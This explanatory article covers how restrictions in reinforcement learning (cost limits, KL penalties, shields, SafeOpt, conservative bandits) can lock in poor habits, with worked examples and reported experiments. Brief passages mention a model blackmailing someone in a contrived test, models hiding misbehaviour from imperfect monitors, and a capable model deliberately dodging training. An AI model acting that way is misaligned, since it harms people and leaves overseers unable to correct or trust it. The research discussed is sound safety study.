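If the step size times the reward difference is 1, the update multiplies the better behaviour's odds by e. A share of 30% then rises to about 54%, but a share of 0.1% rises only to about 0.27%, and a share of zero stays at zero. Training out a habit therefore requires that the agent sometimes tries the better behaviour, that this behaviour earns more reward, and that the update is large enough for the difference in reward to change what the agent does.

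If every update multiplied the odds by e, even rare behaviours would recover quickly. A behaviour with a 0.1% share would pass 50% after seven updates, and one with a one-in-a-million share would do so after fourteen. Unwanted behaviours can grow the same way. *Physics of RL* presents a toy model in which reasoning aimed at getting reward starts out very rare but comes to dominate if the training tasks are diverse enough.

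Training works from samples, and a rare behaviour seldom turns up in them. If a model shows the better behaviour in 0.1% of its attempts, fewer than one in a hundred groups of eight attempts will contain it. In the other groups, the behaviour earns no reward because it doesn't appear. Behaviours that are common at the start get more chances to earn reward, so they become more common still. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* refers to "rich-get-richer dynamics", and Geodesic focuses on the state a model is in just before heavy reinforcement learning begins.

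The case of zero does not strictly apply to real language models, because they give every possible answer some tiny probability. One network also produces all the answers, so reinforcing one behaviour can raise the probability of similar ones that the model has never sampled. This may make a missing behaviour more likely, but it may equally strengthen the unwanted habit.

Each of the five kinds of restriction weakens at least one of the three conditions:

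| Restriction | Condition it mainly weakens | Why |
|---|---|---|
| List of permitted actions | Variation | A blocked correction never happens, so it produces no results |
| Cost limit | Variation, reward difference | The agent cannot afford clumsy early attempts, and a penalty on their cost offsets the reward they earn |
| Impact penalty | Reward difference | A correction with large effects loses reward |
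| Pessimism | Reward difference | A margin for uncertainty lowers the estimated value of a rarely tried action |
| KL penalty | Update size | The penalty grows as the correction becomes more common, until it offsets the reward |

Some of these effects are gradual. If an impact penalty cuts a reward advantage from 1 to 0.2, the same update multiplies the odds by about 1.22 instead of 2.72, so the 30% share rises to 34% instead of 54%. More updates could make up the difference.

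Pessimism can reverse the direction of training. In the earlier example of two treatments, the rarely tried one appeared better by 0.30, but it scored 0.17 lower than the familiar one once the margins for uncertainty were subtracted. Further training on the same records would therefore push the agent towards the familiar treatment.

A KL penalty limits the total shift over all of training. If the better behaviour's reward is higher by 1 and the penalty has a weight of 1, the best trade-off multiplies the odds of that behaviour by e relative to the reference policy. A behaviour that the reference policy showed 0.1% of the time would settle at 0.27%, however long training went on. With a weight of 0.1, the factor would be about 22,000, and the same behaviour would rise above 95%. So whether this penalty locks in a habit depends heavily on its weight and on how rare the alternative was.

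Bigger updates are not a safe fix for these problems because they also make an agent commit early to one behavior, as Mei and colleagues proved for natural policy gradient.

The calculation also assumes that the better behaviour earns more reward. If a harmful habit earns more than its harmless alternative, the same update makes the habit more common. A restriction that keeps updates small then slows the damage, and one that penalises the harm can make the harmless alternative earn more.

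### Changing the reward or the examples

Soubki and colleagues suggest a remedy that works on the reward difference. Once developers notice that training is amplifying an unwanted trait, they can subtract a penalty for it:

new reward = task reward − λ × trait score

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. They propose this penalty but do not test it. It depends on detecting the trait, and Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, warn that penalising what an imperfect monitor catches can teach a model to misbehave in ways the monitor misses. The penalty must also differ between attempts in a group, because GRPO cancels any deduction they all share.

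Developers can supply the missing variation by training the model on example answers that someone else wrote. Deleting bad examples is a weaker measure. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied flaws that Google's Gemini had picked up from example answers, including confusion about the date and a willingness to blackmail someone in a highly contrived test. For some small sets of prompts, they found that dropping the examples left these flaws in place, while replacing the answers with a different teacher model's removed them. This fits the derivation, in which a better behaviour has to appear before training can strengthen it. The result doesn't test the derivation, though, because the models were imitating examples and the researchers do not know exactly which features of the data transmitted the flaws.

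*Training for Alignment* (Gao and Wolitzky, 2026) models how hard a trainer should push a correction. The trainer can prescribe an agent's actions in some situations but not in others. Training shifts the agent's underlying bias, which governs what the agent does in untrained situations. Because the agent also gives weight to its original bias, the best training normally over-corrects, prescribing actions beyond the ideal in the trained situations to improve behaviour elsewhere.

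That advice depends on what the trainer knows. If the trainer judges training by a more pessimistic standard, under-correction or no training at all may be best. Gao and Wolitzky also find that it helps for an agent's preferences to change easily when the trainer knows which biases are possible and full alignment is one of the possibilities. Otherwise, it can do harm. An agent that keeps its existing habits is therefore sometimes safer, even if some of those habits are flawed.

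### Motivations that earn the same reward

The flaws described so far all affect what a model does in training. In 2026 some safety researchers argued that developers should also shape the *motivations* a model explores, meaning high-level patterns inside the model that influence its behaviour across many situations. They make no claim about feelings. One model might help a user because it tends to be helpful, and another because it expects to gain something later. The two could write identical answers throughout training but behave quite differently afterwards.

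Two motivations that lead to the same action earn the same reward, so in terms of the Price equation, reward alone does not select for one over the other. The proponents regard this as an opportunity as well as a danger. When developers block an action that earns high reward, training still favours any way around the block. Training is less likely to undo their work if they instead encourage a better motivation for the same action, because the model gives up no reward.

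Some evidence supports this. Changing the instructions given with a task during training can change how a model behaves elsewhere, even if its behaviour on the task stays the same. But the proponents concede that no experiment has cleanly separated the effect of motivations from that of actions.

Puria (2026) suggests in *Puria's Shortform* that strongly rewarding a behaviour makes the model more skilful at it and strengthens the motivation behind it, at the expense of other motivations the model could have acted on. Both changes would carry over to similar tasks. However, Puria urges humility about how well anyone can yet predict the results of intervening on motivations.

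Critics have good reasons for doubt. If many motivations, including a deceptive one, produce the same rewarded answers, good behaviour in training cannot show that developers have instilled the motivation they wanted. Developers could look for that motivation in the model's internal activity and use what they find to guide training. But if reward still favours the unwanted behaviour, training may produce a form of it that these measurements do not detect. A capable model might also deliberately avoid behaviour that training would otherwise reinforce or correct.

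Developers can also cause entrenchment by steering an agent's motivations. If they settle on a flawed motivation that earns full reward on every training task, more training on those tasks will not put it at a disadvantage. To correct it, they would need tasks where the flawed motivation and a better one lead to different actions, and a reward that favours the better action.

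## Do agents trained under a cost limit get stuck?

In several experiments, agents under a limit on harm ended up doing almost nothing. In at least one of these experiments, a useful policy within the limit certainly existed. The likely cause is that the agent overestimated the harm some action would do, avoided the action, and so never corrected the estimate.

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated robot tasks that score reward and harm separately, helped popularise training under cost limits. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei gave a practical reason for keeping the two scores apart. A fixed penalty for harm can be too small to prevent it, as in the earlier collision example, or so severe that the agent learns nothing. With a cost limit, the training algorithm finds the size of the penalty. On their 18 tasks, the Lagrangian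 method, a simple way of doing this, beat the more elaborate Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which recalculates the penalty from scratch at every update.

### How training sets a price on harm

The Lagrangian method gives each policy π a single score:

R(π) − λ × (C(π) − d)

As before, R is the average total reward, C the average total cost and d the limit. The multiplier λ is the price of one unit of cost. Training repeats four steps:

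1. The agent acts, and the algorithm records the rewards and costs.
2. Networks known as critics update their estimates of the future reward and cost of each action.
3. The policy shifts towards actions with a high estimated reward minus λ times the estimated cost.
4. The price changes: new λ = max(0, λ + step size × (estimated cost − d)).

With a limit of 10 and a step size of 0.1, an estimated cost of 14 raises the penalty weight on cost by 0.4, and an estimated cost of 6 lowers it by 0.4. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that the weight and the policy can oscillate. If the weight changes too slowly, the agent exceeds the limit for a while, and the weight may then overshoot. A common remedy is a PID controller, a tool from engineering that also adjusts the weight according to the size of the current excess and how fast the cost is rising. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement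 Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) generalises this controller and reports less oscillation in simulation.

These refinements improve the timing of the penalty, but the agent can still misjudge an action's cost. Setting a separate penalty for each situation can add another error. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a network trained to set these penalties may penalise safe situations because they are near dangerous ones.

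### How a wrong estimate survives

Suppose a delivery robot must choose between two routes under a cost limit of 10. After some early accidents, the penalty weight on cost is 3, and the robot overestimates the cost of the direct route.

| Route | Reward | True cost | Estimated cost | Reward − 3 × estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 20 | 8 | 14 | −22 |
| Detour | 12 | 10 | 10 | −18 |

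The robot takes the detour. With the correct estimate, the direct route would score −4, well above the detour. But because of the hot stove effect, the robot's estimate for the unused direct route stays at 14. The price also stays the same, because the detour's cost equals the limit. The robot therefore keeps taking the detour forever, which obeys the limit but earns less and does more damage than the direct route would.

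A falling price can sometimes free the agent, which a fixed penalty can't do. If the detour cost only 6, the price would drop by 0.4 at each update and reach 0.6 after six updates. The direct route would then score 11.6 and the detour 8.4, so the robot would try the direct route again and could discover its true cost.

But a falling penalty on cost helps only if the penalty actually falls, the robot has already learned that the direct route earns a high reward, and its policy still allows the switch. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) describes a version in which the penalty depends on the critics' estimates. If the critics overestimate the cost of the detour too, the penalty may stay high even though the robot is doing little harm.

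### The agent that took neither path

The clearest case of a stuck agent comes from GuardedMaze, a small maze where two paths lead to a goal. McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025) trained agents in it for *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. The short path passes a spot where a guard sometimes stands. Passing that spot costs 20 if the guard is there and 2 otherwise, and the agent can't see which in advance. The long path always costs 4, and the cost limit is 5. The agent loses one point of reward per step for the first 32 steps and gains 16 at the goal, so the short path earns more reward.

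If the guard is there 15% of the time, the short path costs 0.15 × 20 + 0.85 × 2 = 4.7 on average. At 10%, it costs 3.8. An ordinary cost limit applies to this average, so it allows the short path even though an episode with the guard present costs four times the limit. A *risk-averse* agent rules this out by applying the limit to the average cost of its worst episodes, here the worst 5%. On the short path, the guard is present in all of those, so their average cost is 20. Only the long path reaches the goal within the limit.

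McCarthy and colleagues ran each method ten times at each guard probability, for 500,000 steps per run. As expected, an agent with an ordinary limit always learned the short path. An established risk-averse method, Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic (WCSAC), learned the long path in six of ten runs with the 15% guard and in three of ten with the 10% guard. It could get stuck on a policy that took neither path, even though the researchers had placed a small bonus in one corner to draw agents towards the long path, which agents in early experiments had explored too little.

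They think the agent fails because it overestimates the cost of the long path and so explores cautiously. Their main evidence is that a remedy aimed at this supposed cause works.

The remedy, Optimistic Risk-averse Actor Critic (ORAC), keeps the cautious policy but gathers experience with a bolder one. It trains several cost critics from different random starting points and treats their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. When exploring, the agent assumes that reward is at the high end of its estimates and cost at the low end:

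optimistic cost = average estimate − β × standard deviation of the estimates

Here β sets the degree of optimism. The agent also uses a lower price while exploring if the optimistic cost is within the limit:

exploration price = max(0, λ − (d − optimistic cost))

In the delivery example, suppose two critics estimate the cost of the direct route at 10 and 18. Their average is 14 and their standard deviation is 4. With β = 2, the value used in the maze, the optimistic cost is 14 − 8 = 6. The exploration price is then max(0, 3 − 4) = 0, so exploration favours the direct route for its reward, and a trip can reveal that its cost is 8. If both critics had estimated 14, the optimistic cost would also be 14. This reliance on disagreement is a weakness, because all the critics learn from the same experience and may make the same mistake.

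ORAC learned the long path in all ten runs with the 15% guard and in eight with the 10% guard. It also needed fewer steps on average than WCSAC, 230,000 against 308,000 with the 15% guard and 263,000 against 425,000 with the 10% guard. But these averages count each failed run as 500,000 steps. Without the failed runs, WCSAC is faster with the 15% guard, averaging 180,000 steps, while ORAC is faster with the 10% guard, averaging about 204,000 against 250,000. The evidence that optimism made agents less likely to get stuck is therefore stronger than the evidence that it made them learn faster.

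### Larger tasks show smaller gains

McCarthy and colleagues also tested the methods on two robot tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym, and on CityLearn, a simulation of a building's energy use. In PointGoal1 a robot must reach a target while avoiding hazards, and in PointButton1 it must press the right buttons among moving obstacles. In CityLearn, the reward reflects the building's demand on the electricity grid, and the cost measures how far the indoor temperature strays from the desired one. Power cuts happen at random. In the table, "worst episodes" means the worst half of episodes for the robot tasks and the worst 5% for CityLearn.

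| Task and cost limit | Method | Reward | Average cost | Average cost of worst episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1, 10 | Ordinary limit | 35.1 | 15.5 | 25.4 |
| | WCSAC | 33.8 | 5.0 | 8.7 |
| | ORAC | 34.2 | 4.9 | 8.9 |
| PointButton1, 10 | Ordinary limit | 14.6 | 19.7 | 29.4 |
| | WCSAC | 14.2 | 6.7 | 11.9 |
| | ORAC | 13.9 | 5.4 | 9.6 |
| CityLearn, 720 | Ordinary limit | −606 | 773 | 861 |
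| | WCSAC | −1,418 | 623 | 700 |
| | ORAC | −1,299 | 630 | 703 |

The differences between WCSAC and ORAC on the robot tasks are small compared with the variation between runs, and neither method got stuck there the way WCSAC did in the maze. When the limit applied to the worst quarter of episodes in PointButton1, ORAC earned more reward than WCSAC (11.2 against 10.1), but both broke the limit, with costs of 12.7 and 11.4. In CityLearn, ORAC's reward was about 8% less negative than WCSAC's. During power cuts, the temperature was outside the comfortable range 65% of the time with ORAC and 70% with WCSAC.

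The agents with an ordinary limit exceeded even their average cost limit on all three tasks, so this kind of training can fail in ways other than getting stuck.

ORAC aims for a safe final policy, and McCarthy and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't guarantee safe exploration. In effect, it relaxes the limit while gathering data. Li and colleagues try to keep exploration within the limit by shortening any bold step that would push the estimated cost over that limit. If the estimate is already over the limit and the step would raise it further, they shrink the step to zero. This protects the agent from real dangers, but it would also stop the delivery robot from correcting its estimate of 14. Li and colleagues note that their method controls costs poorly when the estimates are unreliable, especially early in training.

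### When early accidents make everything look dangerous

An agent may come to overrate danger in general. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (Mani, Mai and colleagues, 2025) reports this in a grid world where an agent had to cross an island without entering the water. Falling in ended the episode with a heavy penalty. After early falls, a standard agent gave low values to safe and risky squares alike, and it moved back and forth between two or three squares near the start until time ran out. A similar agent that was told how far each square was from the water explored more widely and learned to reach the goal. This test used a penalty in the reward, not a cost limit.

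Mani and colleagues found similar caution under a cost limit when they used CPO to train a simulated robot hand to turn a pen. Each drop counted as a cost of 1. Lower limits led to fewer drops but worse performance, and at a limit of 0.01, or one drop per hundred attempts, the hand stopped moving. They call this a local optimum, meaning that no small change improves the policy, although a better policy exists. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't show that a hand could learn to turn the pen and still meet that limit. GuardedMaze, by contrast, was designed so that a better policy exists within the limit.

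Their remedy is a second network that predicts how many steps each state is from harm. The agent receives this prediction as part of its input. They trained the network on experience from many recent policies, which worked better than using the current policy alone. They added the network to four safe-training methods and tested them on four tasks, with five runs each. The table gives the results for CPO and for TRPO-PID, a Lagrangian method with a PID controller.

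| Task | Measure | CPO | CPO with predictions | TRPO-PID | TRPO-PID with predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot hand | Reward | 4,154 | 7,176 | 4,809 | 5,963 |
| | Drops during training | 6,667 | 4,797 | 6,629 | 5,311 |
| Driving | Success rate | 9% | 47% | 8% | 12% |
| | Total cost during training | 2,715 | 1,997 | 2,471 | 2,001 |
| PointGoal1 | Reward | 6.25 | 11.63 | 2.96 | 7.31 |
| PointButton1 | Reward | 0.91 | 2.21 | 0.15 | 1.38 |

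Better information about where the danger lay raised average performance and reduced average harm in all sixteen combinations of method and task. Results varied widely between runs, and the 47% success rate in driving, for example, had a standard deviation of 34 percentage points. Still, the consistent direction suggests that the original agents were not simply giving up reward in exchange for safety.

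Some researchers reset part of an agent's network during training so that its first experiences don't dominate. Resets worked less well when Mani and colleagues tried them on the island. The agent had many more accidents and performed little better.

The shape of a penalty can also make an agent too cautious. Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, consider a robot that must reach a rock on the far side of a pond. If training keeps rewarding the robot for getting further below the cost limit, the robot may stay so far from the water that it never reaches the rock. Their method makes this bonus level off, so extra caution soon brings no further reward.

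### A filter that made it hard to leave danger

An agent can have trouble moving away from danger even when it knows exactly where the danger is. ATACOM, a safety filter for robots, slows movement towards a nearby boundary, such as the edge of a table. The original version also slowed movement away from the boundary. If the filter cut speed to a tenth, a robot trying to back away at 10 centimetres per second would move at only 1 centimetre per second.

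*Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Magliano, Liu and colleagues, 2026) changes the filter so that it ignores a boundary unless an action would bring the robot closer to it. With an accurate model of the robot, this keeps the original safety guarantee because the filter still acts whenever the robot approaches a boundary.

The experiments compared the new filter with the original one and with unrestricted learning, using 15 runs per method. The tasks were air hockey with a realistic robot arm, air hockey with a simpler flat arm, and a drone that follows a moving target around an obstacle. The comparison is based on learning curves rather than summary figures. Agents with the new filter learned faster than those with the original on every task and generally performed better at the end. They broke the constraints slightly more in the first stage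 of training and about as often or less after that, though violations were close to zero with either filter.

When the agent controlled the flat arm's velocity, the change also helped a version of ATACOM that learns its constraints from data. The change had no clear effect when the agent controlled acceleration.

Restrictions did not always slow learning in these experiments. The unrestricted learner could not learn the realistic air hockey task at all, which Magliano and colleagues attribute to it not having information about the constraints. A well-designed filter can help an agent by ruling out useless actions as well as dangerous ones.

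### When danger looks cheap

Agents also make the opposite mistake of underestimating cost, and loosening their limits then leads to more harm. Suppose two actions each truly cost 11, the limit is 10, and each estimate is equally likely to be 3 too high or 3 too low. Training to reduce cost selects the action with the lower estimate, which is 8 three-quarters of the time and 14 otherwise. The selected action's estimated cost therefore averages 9.5, which is within the limit even though both actions exceed it.

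Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) found this error in practice in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*. The critics' estimates for both CPO and a PID Lagrangian method were consistently lower during training than the actual costs, averaged over 1,000 episodes. Gao and colleagues identify this underestimation as a key reason why agents break their limits.

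The MICE method stores unsafe states in a memory and adds an extra cost to states that resemble them. It reduces the extra cost if the cost estimates become too high. The tests covered eight simulated tasks with a cost limit of 25, using six runs of ten million steps for each method. Agents trained with MICE broke the limit less than those trained with the other methods, and earned similar or better rewards. Replacing the memory with a fixed extra cost gave worse rewards, and a fixed cost of 5 led to more violations than a fixed cost of 3, so indiscriminate caution did not reliably make the agents safer.

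These results are compatible with those from the maze. The hot stove effect makes overestimates of danger last longer than underestimates, and Gao and colleagues' test could easily miss overestimates of the danger of actions the agent had abandoned, because it measured the cost of following the agent's current policy.

Optimism can lead an agent to exceed its cost limit, because the agent can't know in advance which kind of error it is making. Given the two critics' estimates of 10 and 18 for the direct route's cost, the delivery robot would take that route whether the true cost was 8 or 14. If the cost was 8, the robot would escape a poor habit, but if it was 14, the robot would exceed its limit to learn that its caution was right.

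### Were the stuck agents harmful?

Most of the stuck agents in these experiments performed poorly but did little harm. An agent that takes neither path through the maze incurs no cost, and a robot hand that never moves does little damage. The driving agents came closest to being harmful, since they rarely completed their route but still incurred high costs. But those costs were measured over the whole of training, so they don't show that the agents settled on a policy that kept causing collisions.

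Most of these agents also started untrained, so their limits kept them from learning a good policy rather than preserving a bad one they already had. To test whether a limit can lock in a harmful habit, researchers could start with an agent whose habit is damaging but within its cost limit, then see whether the limit keeps it from finding a less damaging alternative. The delivery robot shows how this could happen, since it keeps causing a cost of 10 when it could cause 8.

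The outcome could be worse if the cost signal omits the harm. Ray and colleagues discuss the objection that cost limits only move the problem of specifying good behaviour from the reward to the cost. They reply that developers can learn cost functions from human judgements, and that a rule against hitting people should carry over between tasks better than a reward for assembling a particular product.

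The usual measurements can miss a harm that the cost signal omits. Ray and colleagues recommend judging an agent by its final reward, its final cost and its average cost during training. An agent that never moves may score perfectly on both cost measures, but its low reward reveals the problem. If a habit earns high reward and its harm isn't in the cost signal, the agent could do well on all three measures.

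## What happens when an agent may try only what looks safe so far?

Where a limit on average harm is too loose, designers can let the agent try only what it can first show to be safe. For example, doctors who treat spinal injuries with electrical stimulation cannot try settings at random, because a bad one may be painful. But they can start with a setting they know is tolerable and move to similar ones. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) turned this idea into an algorithm called SafeOpt.

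### How SafeOpt expands the safe set

SafeOpt looks for the best setting of a system by testing one setting at a time. The designer supplies a safety threshold, at least one safe setting to start from, and a *Lipschitz constant*, L, which is an upper bound on how fast the safety score can change between settings. The algorithm then repeats four steps:

1. A statistical model called a Gaussian process uses the results so far to give each setting a range that very probably contains its true score.
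2. SafeOpt certifies a new setting as safe if some certified setting satisfies this condition: low end of its range − L × distance to the new setting ≥ threshold.
3. Among the certified settings, it picks out those that might be the best and those that might certify new neighbours if they scored well.
4. It tests whichever of these has the widest range.

In the original version, one score measures both reward and safety. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) extends the method to robots with several separate safety measures.

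The third step makes SafeOpt test settings at the edge of the safe set even when they look unrewarding. Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with a simpler method that always tests the certified setting whose reward could be highest. They used 100 random test functions and 100 safe starting points for each. The simpler method did worse on average because it sometimes passed over low-reward settings at the edge and got stuck. So an agent can settle into a poor habit even when its safety rule allows the tests that would lead to a better one.

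Sui and colleagues prove that, with high probability, SafeOpt never tests an unsafe setting and eventually finds a setting almost as good as the best reachable one. A setting is *reachable* if SafeOpt can certify it as safe from the starting point, directly or through a chain of other certified settings.

### Why a narrow gap stops the search

Suppose an engineer is tuning a drone with a dial that runs from 0 to 10. The drone must stay at least 50 centimetres from the walls. Its safety score is the number of centimetres it has beyond that minimum, so the threshold is 0. Moving the dial by 1 changes the score by at most 10, so L is 10.

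At setting 0 the drone has 20 centimetres to spare, so every setting up to 2 is certified as safe. A test at 2 shows 25 centimetres to spare, which raises the limit to 4.5. A test at 4.5 shows 12 centimetres to spare, which raises the limit to 5.7.

Now suppose the drone wobbles between settings 6.0 and 6.1 and comes slightly too close to the wall. Its score at 6.0 is exactly 0, so its score can be at most 3 at 5.7 and at most 1 at 5.9. Neither score allows SafeOpt to certify a setting beyond 6.0. The steps get shorter as the search approaches the gap, and SafeOpt can't use any setting on the near side to certify one on the far side, so it will never find the best setting if that is 8.

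The same argument works for any gap. If x is a safe setting and z an unsafe one, then

score at x ≤ score at z + L × distance from x to z

The score at z is below the threshold, so the agent cannot use x to certify that z, or any setting farther from x, is safe. With only one dial, the agent cannot get around the unsafe settings, though with two it might find a safe path.

A gap of any width stops the search, because a strict threshold rules out a half-centimetre shortfall just as it rules out a crash. Yet a narrow gap can be only slightly unsafe. Over a gap a tenth of a step wide, the drone's score can fall by at most half a centimetre before it must rise again, so the search could cross if the engineer accepted 49 centimetres of clearance instead of 50.

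Sui and colleagues point out that no safe method with the same information can guarantee finding the best setting overall. In their tests, an unrestricted method found settings that were better, on average, than the best reachable ones, but it also tested unsafe settings. Later work has the same limit. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025), for example, guarantees finding only the best setting within the reachable set.

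*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) notes that some popular variants drop the Lipschitz constant. These variants can certify a setting as safe using the model's prediction for that setting, so the proof about gaps does not strictly apply to them. But the predictions usually become less certain farther from the tested settings, so a wide gap is still hard to cross.

The drone stuck below setting 6 has a poor habit. The habit would be harmful if the safety score left out something, such as noise that disturbs people nearby, and the quieter settings were beyond the gap.

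### Reaching a separate safe region

SafeOpt treats each test as impossible to stop once it has begun. An engineer testing a robot, however, can often watch and step in. *GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) uses this ability to intervene to reach safe regions that SafeOpt can't, much as a driving instructor with a second brake pedal can let a learner try a difficult junction.

GoSafe begins with ordinary SafeOpt. It then starts the robot at different positions and speeds to learn which of these *states* the robot can recover from, and which policy will keep it safe from each. These become the backup policies. Finally, GoSafe tries policies from anywhere in the range, including ones it cannot certify as safe. If the robot reaches the border of the states it knows how to recover from, a backup policy takes over. Otherwise, GoSafe adds the new policy to the safe set and searches around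 it.

Unlike SafeOpt, GoSafe requires the robot to be able to monitor its state and change policy partway through a test. A doctor who has given a patient a slow-acting drug may be unable to do this. Baumann and colleagues guarantee that GoSafe will find the best policy overall only if that policy keeps the robot within states it can safely learn about. GoSafe can reach a policy that is separated from those it already knows to be safe, but if the best policy passes through unfamiliar states, GoSafe will keep interrupting it.

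Baumann and colleagues tested GoSafe on a Furuta pendulum, a pole that a motor must balance by swinging a horizontal arm. After 20 SafeOpt tests and 100 tests to learn backup policies, the global search found a second safe region. Most of the policies it tried there triggered the backup, but the pole never fell. The best policy in the new region was only slightly better than the best in the old one. Another method, which discouraged failures but didn't rule them out, found a similar policy after 28 tests and 10 failures in one run, and after 18 tests and 7 failures in another.

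There are other ways to cross a gap between safe regions. *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2020) shows that a search can reach the true best setting if it starts with enough safe settings, which an earlier policy or a simulator might supply. *Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* (2024) uses an optimistic estimate of safety, which lets the search move between separate regions. This method guarantees only that each test will be safe with a chosen probability, and its estimate is optimistic only when that probability is below one half.

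### Where expansion stops

An agent may also stop exploring far short of any real danger. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) analyses an agent that acts over many steps and cannot halt partway. The agent's *uncertain model* lists every next state that the agent considers possible after each action. Its *feasible zone* contains the combinations of state and action from which it can stay safe forever, whichever of those possibilities comes true.

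Suppose a robot stands one metre from a staircase, and its model allows a forward command to move it anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5 metres. The command is outside the feasible zone because the robot might fall. The robot then practises on the open floor, where the command always moves it 0.5 metres. If its movement can differ only slightly between nearby places, it can rule out 1.5 metres near the stairs as well. The command may then enter the zone, provided the robot can still stop or turn afterwards. A larger zone lets the robot collect more data, which improves the model and allows the zone to grow further.

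Yang and colleagues prove that the zone never shrinks during this process and the model's uncertainty never grows. With finitely many states and actions, the process must eventually stop at an *equilibrium*, where the zone is as large as the model can support and the model is as precise as data from the zone can make it. More practice inside the zone won't help, because the agent has already learned all it can there. To go further, it needs more knowledge of how the environment changes from place to place.

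They also prove that the zone cannot grow unless data from inside it reduces uncertainty outside it. If the feasible zone has separate parts, they expect the agent to explore only the part where it started.

In the experiments, small changes in prior knowledge made a big difference. One task was to control the acceleration of a point moving along a line. The agent started with exact knowledge of a small area around a resting position. The true Lipschitz constant was 1.73, but the agent used whatever value the researchers gave it.

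| Radius of the known area | Assumed Lipschitz constant | Share of the truly feasible zone explored |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.73 | 0.04% |
| 1 | 1.73 | 0.44% |
| 2 | 1.73 | 100% |
| 2 | 1.90 | 100% |
| 2 | 2.00 | 1.08% |
| 2 | 2.50 | 0.84% |

Overestimating the constant by about 10% only slowed the agent down, but an overestimate of about 16% stopped exploration almost at once. Designers rarely know the exact value, and an underestimate could make the agent do something unsafe. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend starting with a high estimate and lowering it gradually, without going below the true value.

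The agent explored about 52% of the feasible zone in a pendulum task and 96% in a task where a unicycle had to avoid an obstacle. It broke no constraints in any of the tasks. The pendulum result may understate what safe exploration can achieve, because the agent updated its model with an approximate method, as the exact one takes too much computation.

### Shields and fixed lists of permitted actions

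A shield also allows only actions judged safe, but designers usually supply its list of permitted actions, and the list need not grow as the agent learns. *Guardian* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combines such a list with a learner that can propose any action. If the learner proposes a forbidden action, the shield substitutes the nearest permitted one.

The shield also changes how the agent estimates the value of a situation, because the agent counts only the permitted actions it could take next. Otherwise, it would keep heading for situations that look good only because of actions the shield forbids.

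Cai and colleagues tested the agent without the correction in three Atari video games. It still took only permitted actions, and it went about as long before its first violation as it did with the full method. But its scores collapsed after some early progress, which shows that a shield can keep an agent's actions safe while the agent's learning fails.

Across 26 Atari games, the full method averaged 3.02 on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human scores 1. The best rival scored 2.69, and RLPD, which the full method builds on, scored 2.07. Part of the gain came from a better schedule for choosing training data, but removing the shield lowered the score in all six games where the researchers tried it. In *Amidar*, the score fell from 286 to 172. The shielded agent also visited a wider range of states than agents trained with three other safety methods, and nearly as wide a range as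 an unrestricted agent.

In a safety test on the game *Seaquest*, the median time to the first violation was 9,634 steps, compared with 4,156 for the best alternative. Cai and colleagues do not explain how an agent that takes only permitted actions could violate the rules. The precise figures also deserve some caution because the score tables don't show how much results varied between runs, and the text and a table give different averages for one competing method.

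These results suggest that a shield need not discourage exploration among permitted actions. They don't show what happens when the list of permitted actions leaves out one that the agent needs. Cai and colleagues prove that their way of estimating values converges to the best values achievable with permitted actions, so the agent can't make a correction that is not on the list.

### A limit that only delays exploration

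Some limits make the agent wait before it explores. In *Conservative Bandits*, Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016) imagine a company that wants to try new versions of its website, but whose revenue must never fall more than 10% below what the present version, the *baseline*, would have earned. The agent may try another version once its earnings are far enough above that limit to cover a bad result.

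If the baseline pays μ₀ per round on average and the agent may give up a fraction α of that, its margin after t rounds is

total expected reward so far − (1 − α) × μ₀ × t

The margin must never fall below zero. Suppose the baseline gives a reward of 0.5 per round and the agent must average at least 90% of that, or 0.45. Each baseline round then adds 0.05 to the margin. The agent has no data about a new action, so it must allow for a reward of zero, which would reduce the margin by 0.45. Nine baseline rounds add exactly that much. If the new action then gives no reward, the agent's total over ten rounds is 4.5, the minimum allowed.

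Early trials use up a lot of the safety margin because the agent has to assume the worst. As it learns more, they use up less. An action that it knows yields a reward of 0.4 takes only 0.05 from the margin, which is as much as one round of the baseline adds. An action that it knows yields 0.6 adds 0.15, three times as much as the baseline does.

The algorithm, Conservative UCB, considers the action with the highest plausible payoff in each round. It takes that action if the margin would stay at or above zero even in the worst plausible case, and otherwise takes the baseline. With K alternatives and n rounds, Wu and colleagues prove that with high probability its regret is at most of the order of

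√(nKL) + KL ÷ (αμ₀)

where L here is a factor that grows very slowly with n. The first term is the usual regret of an agent without the restriction, and the second is the price of caution. Between ten thousand rounds and a million, the first term grows at least tenfold while the second barely changes. Caution therefore accounts for a shrinking share of the total.

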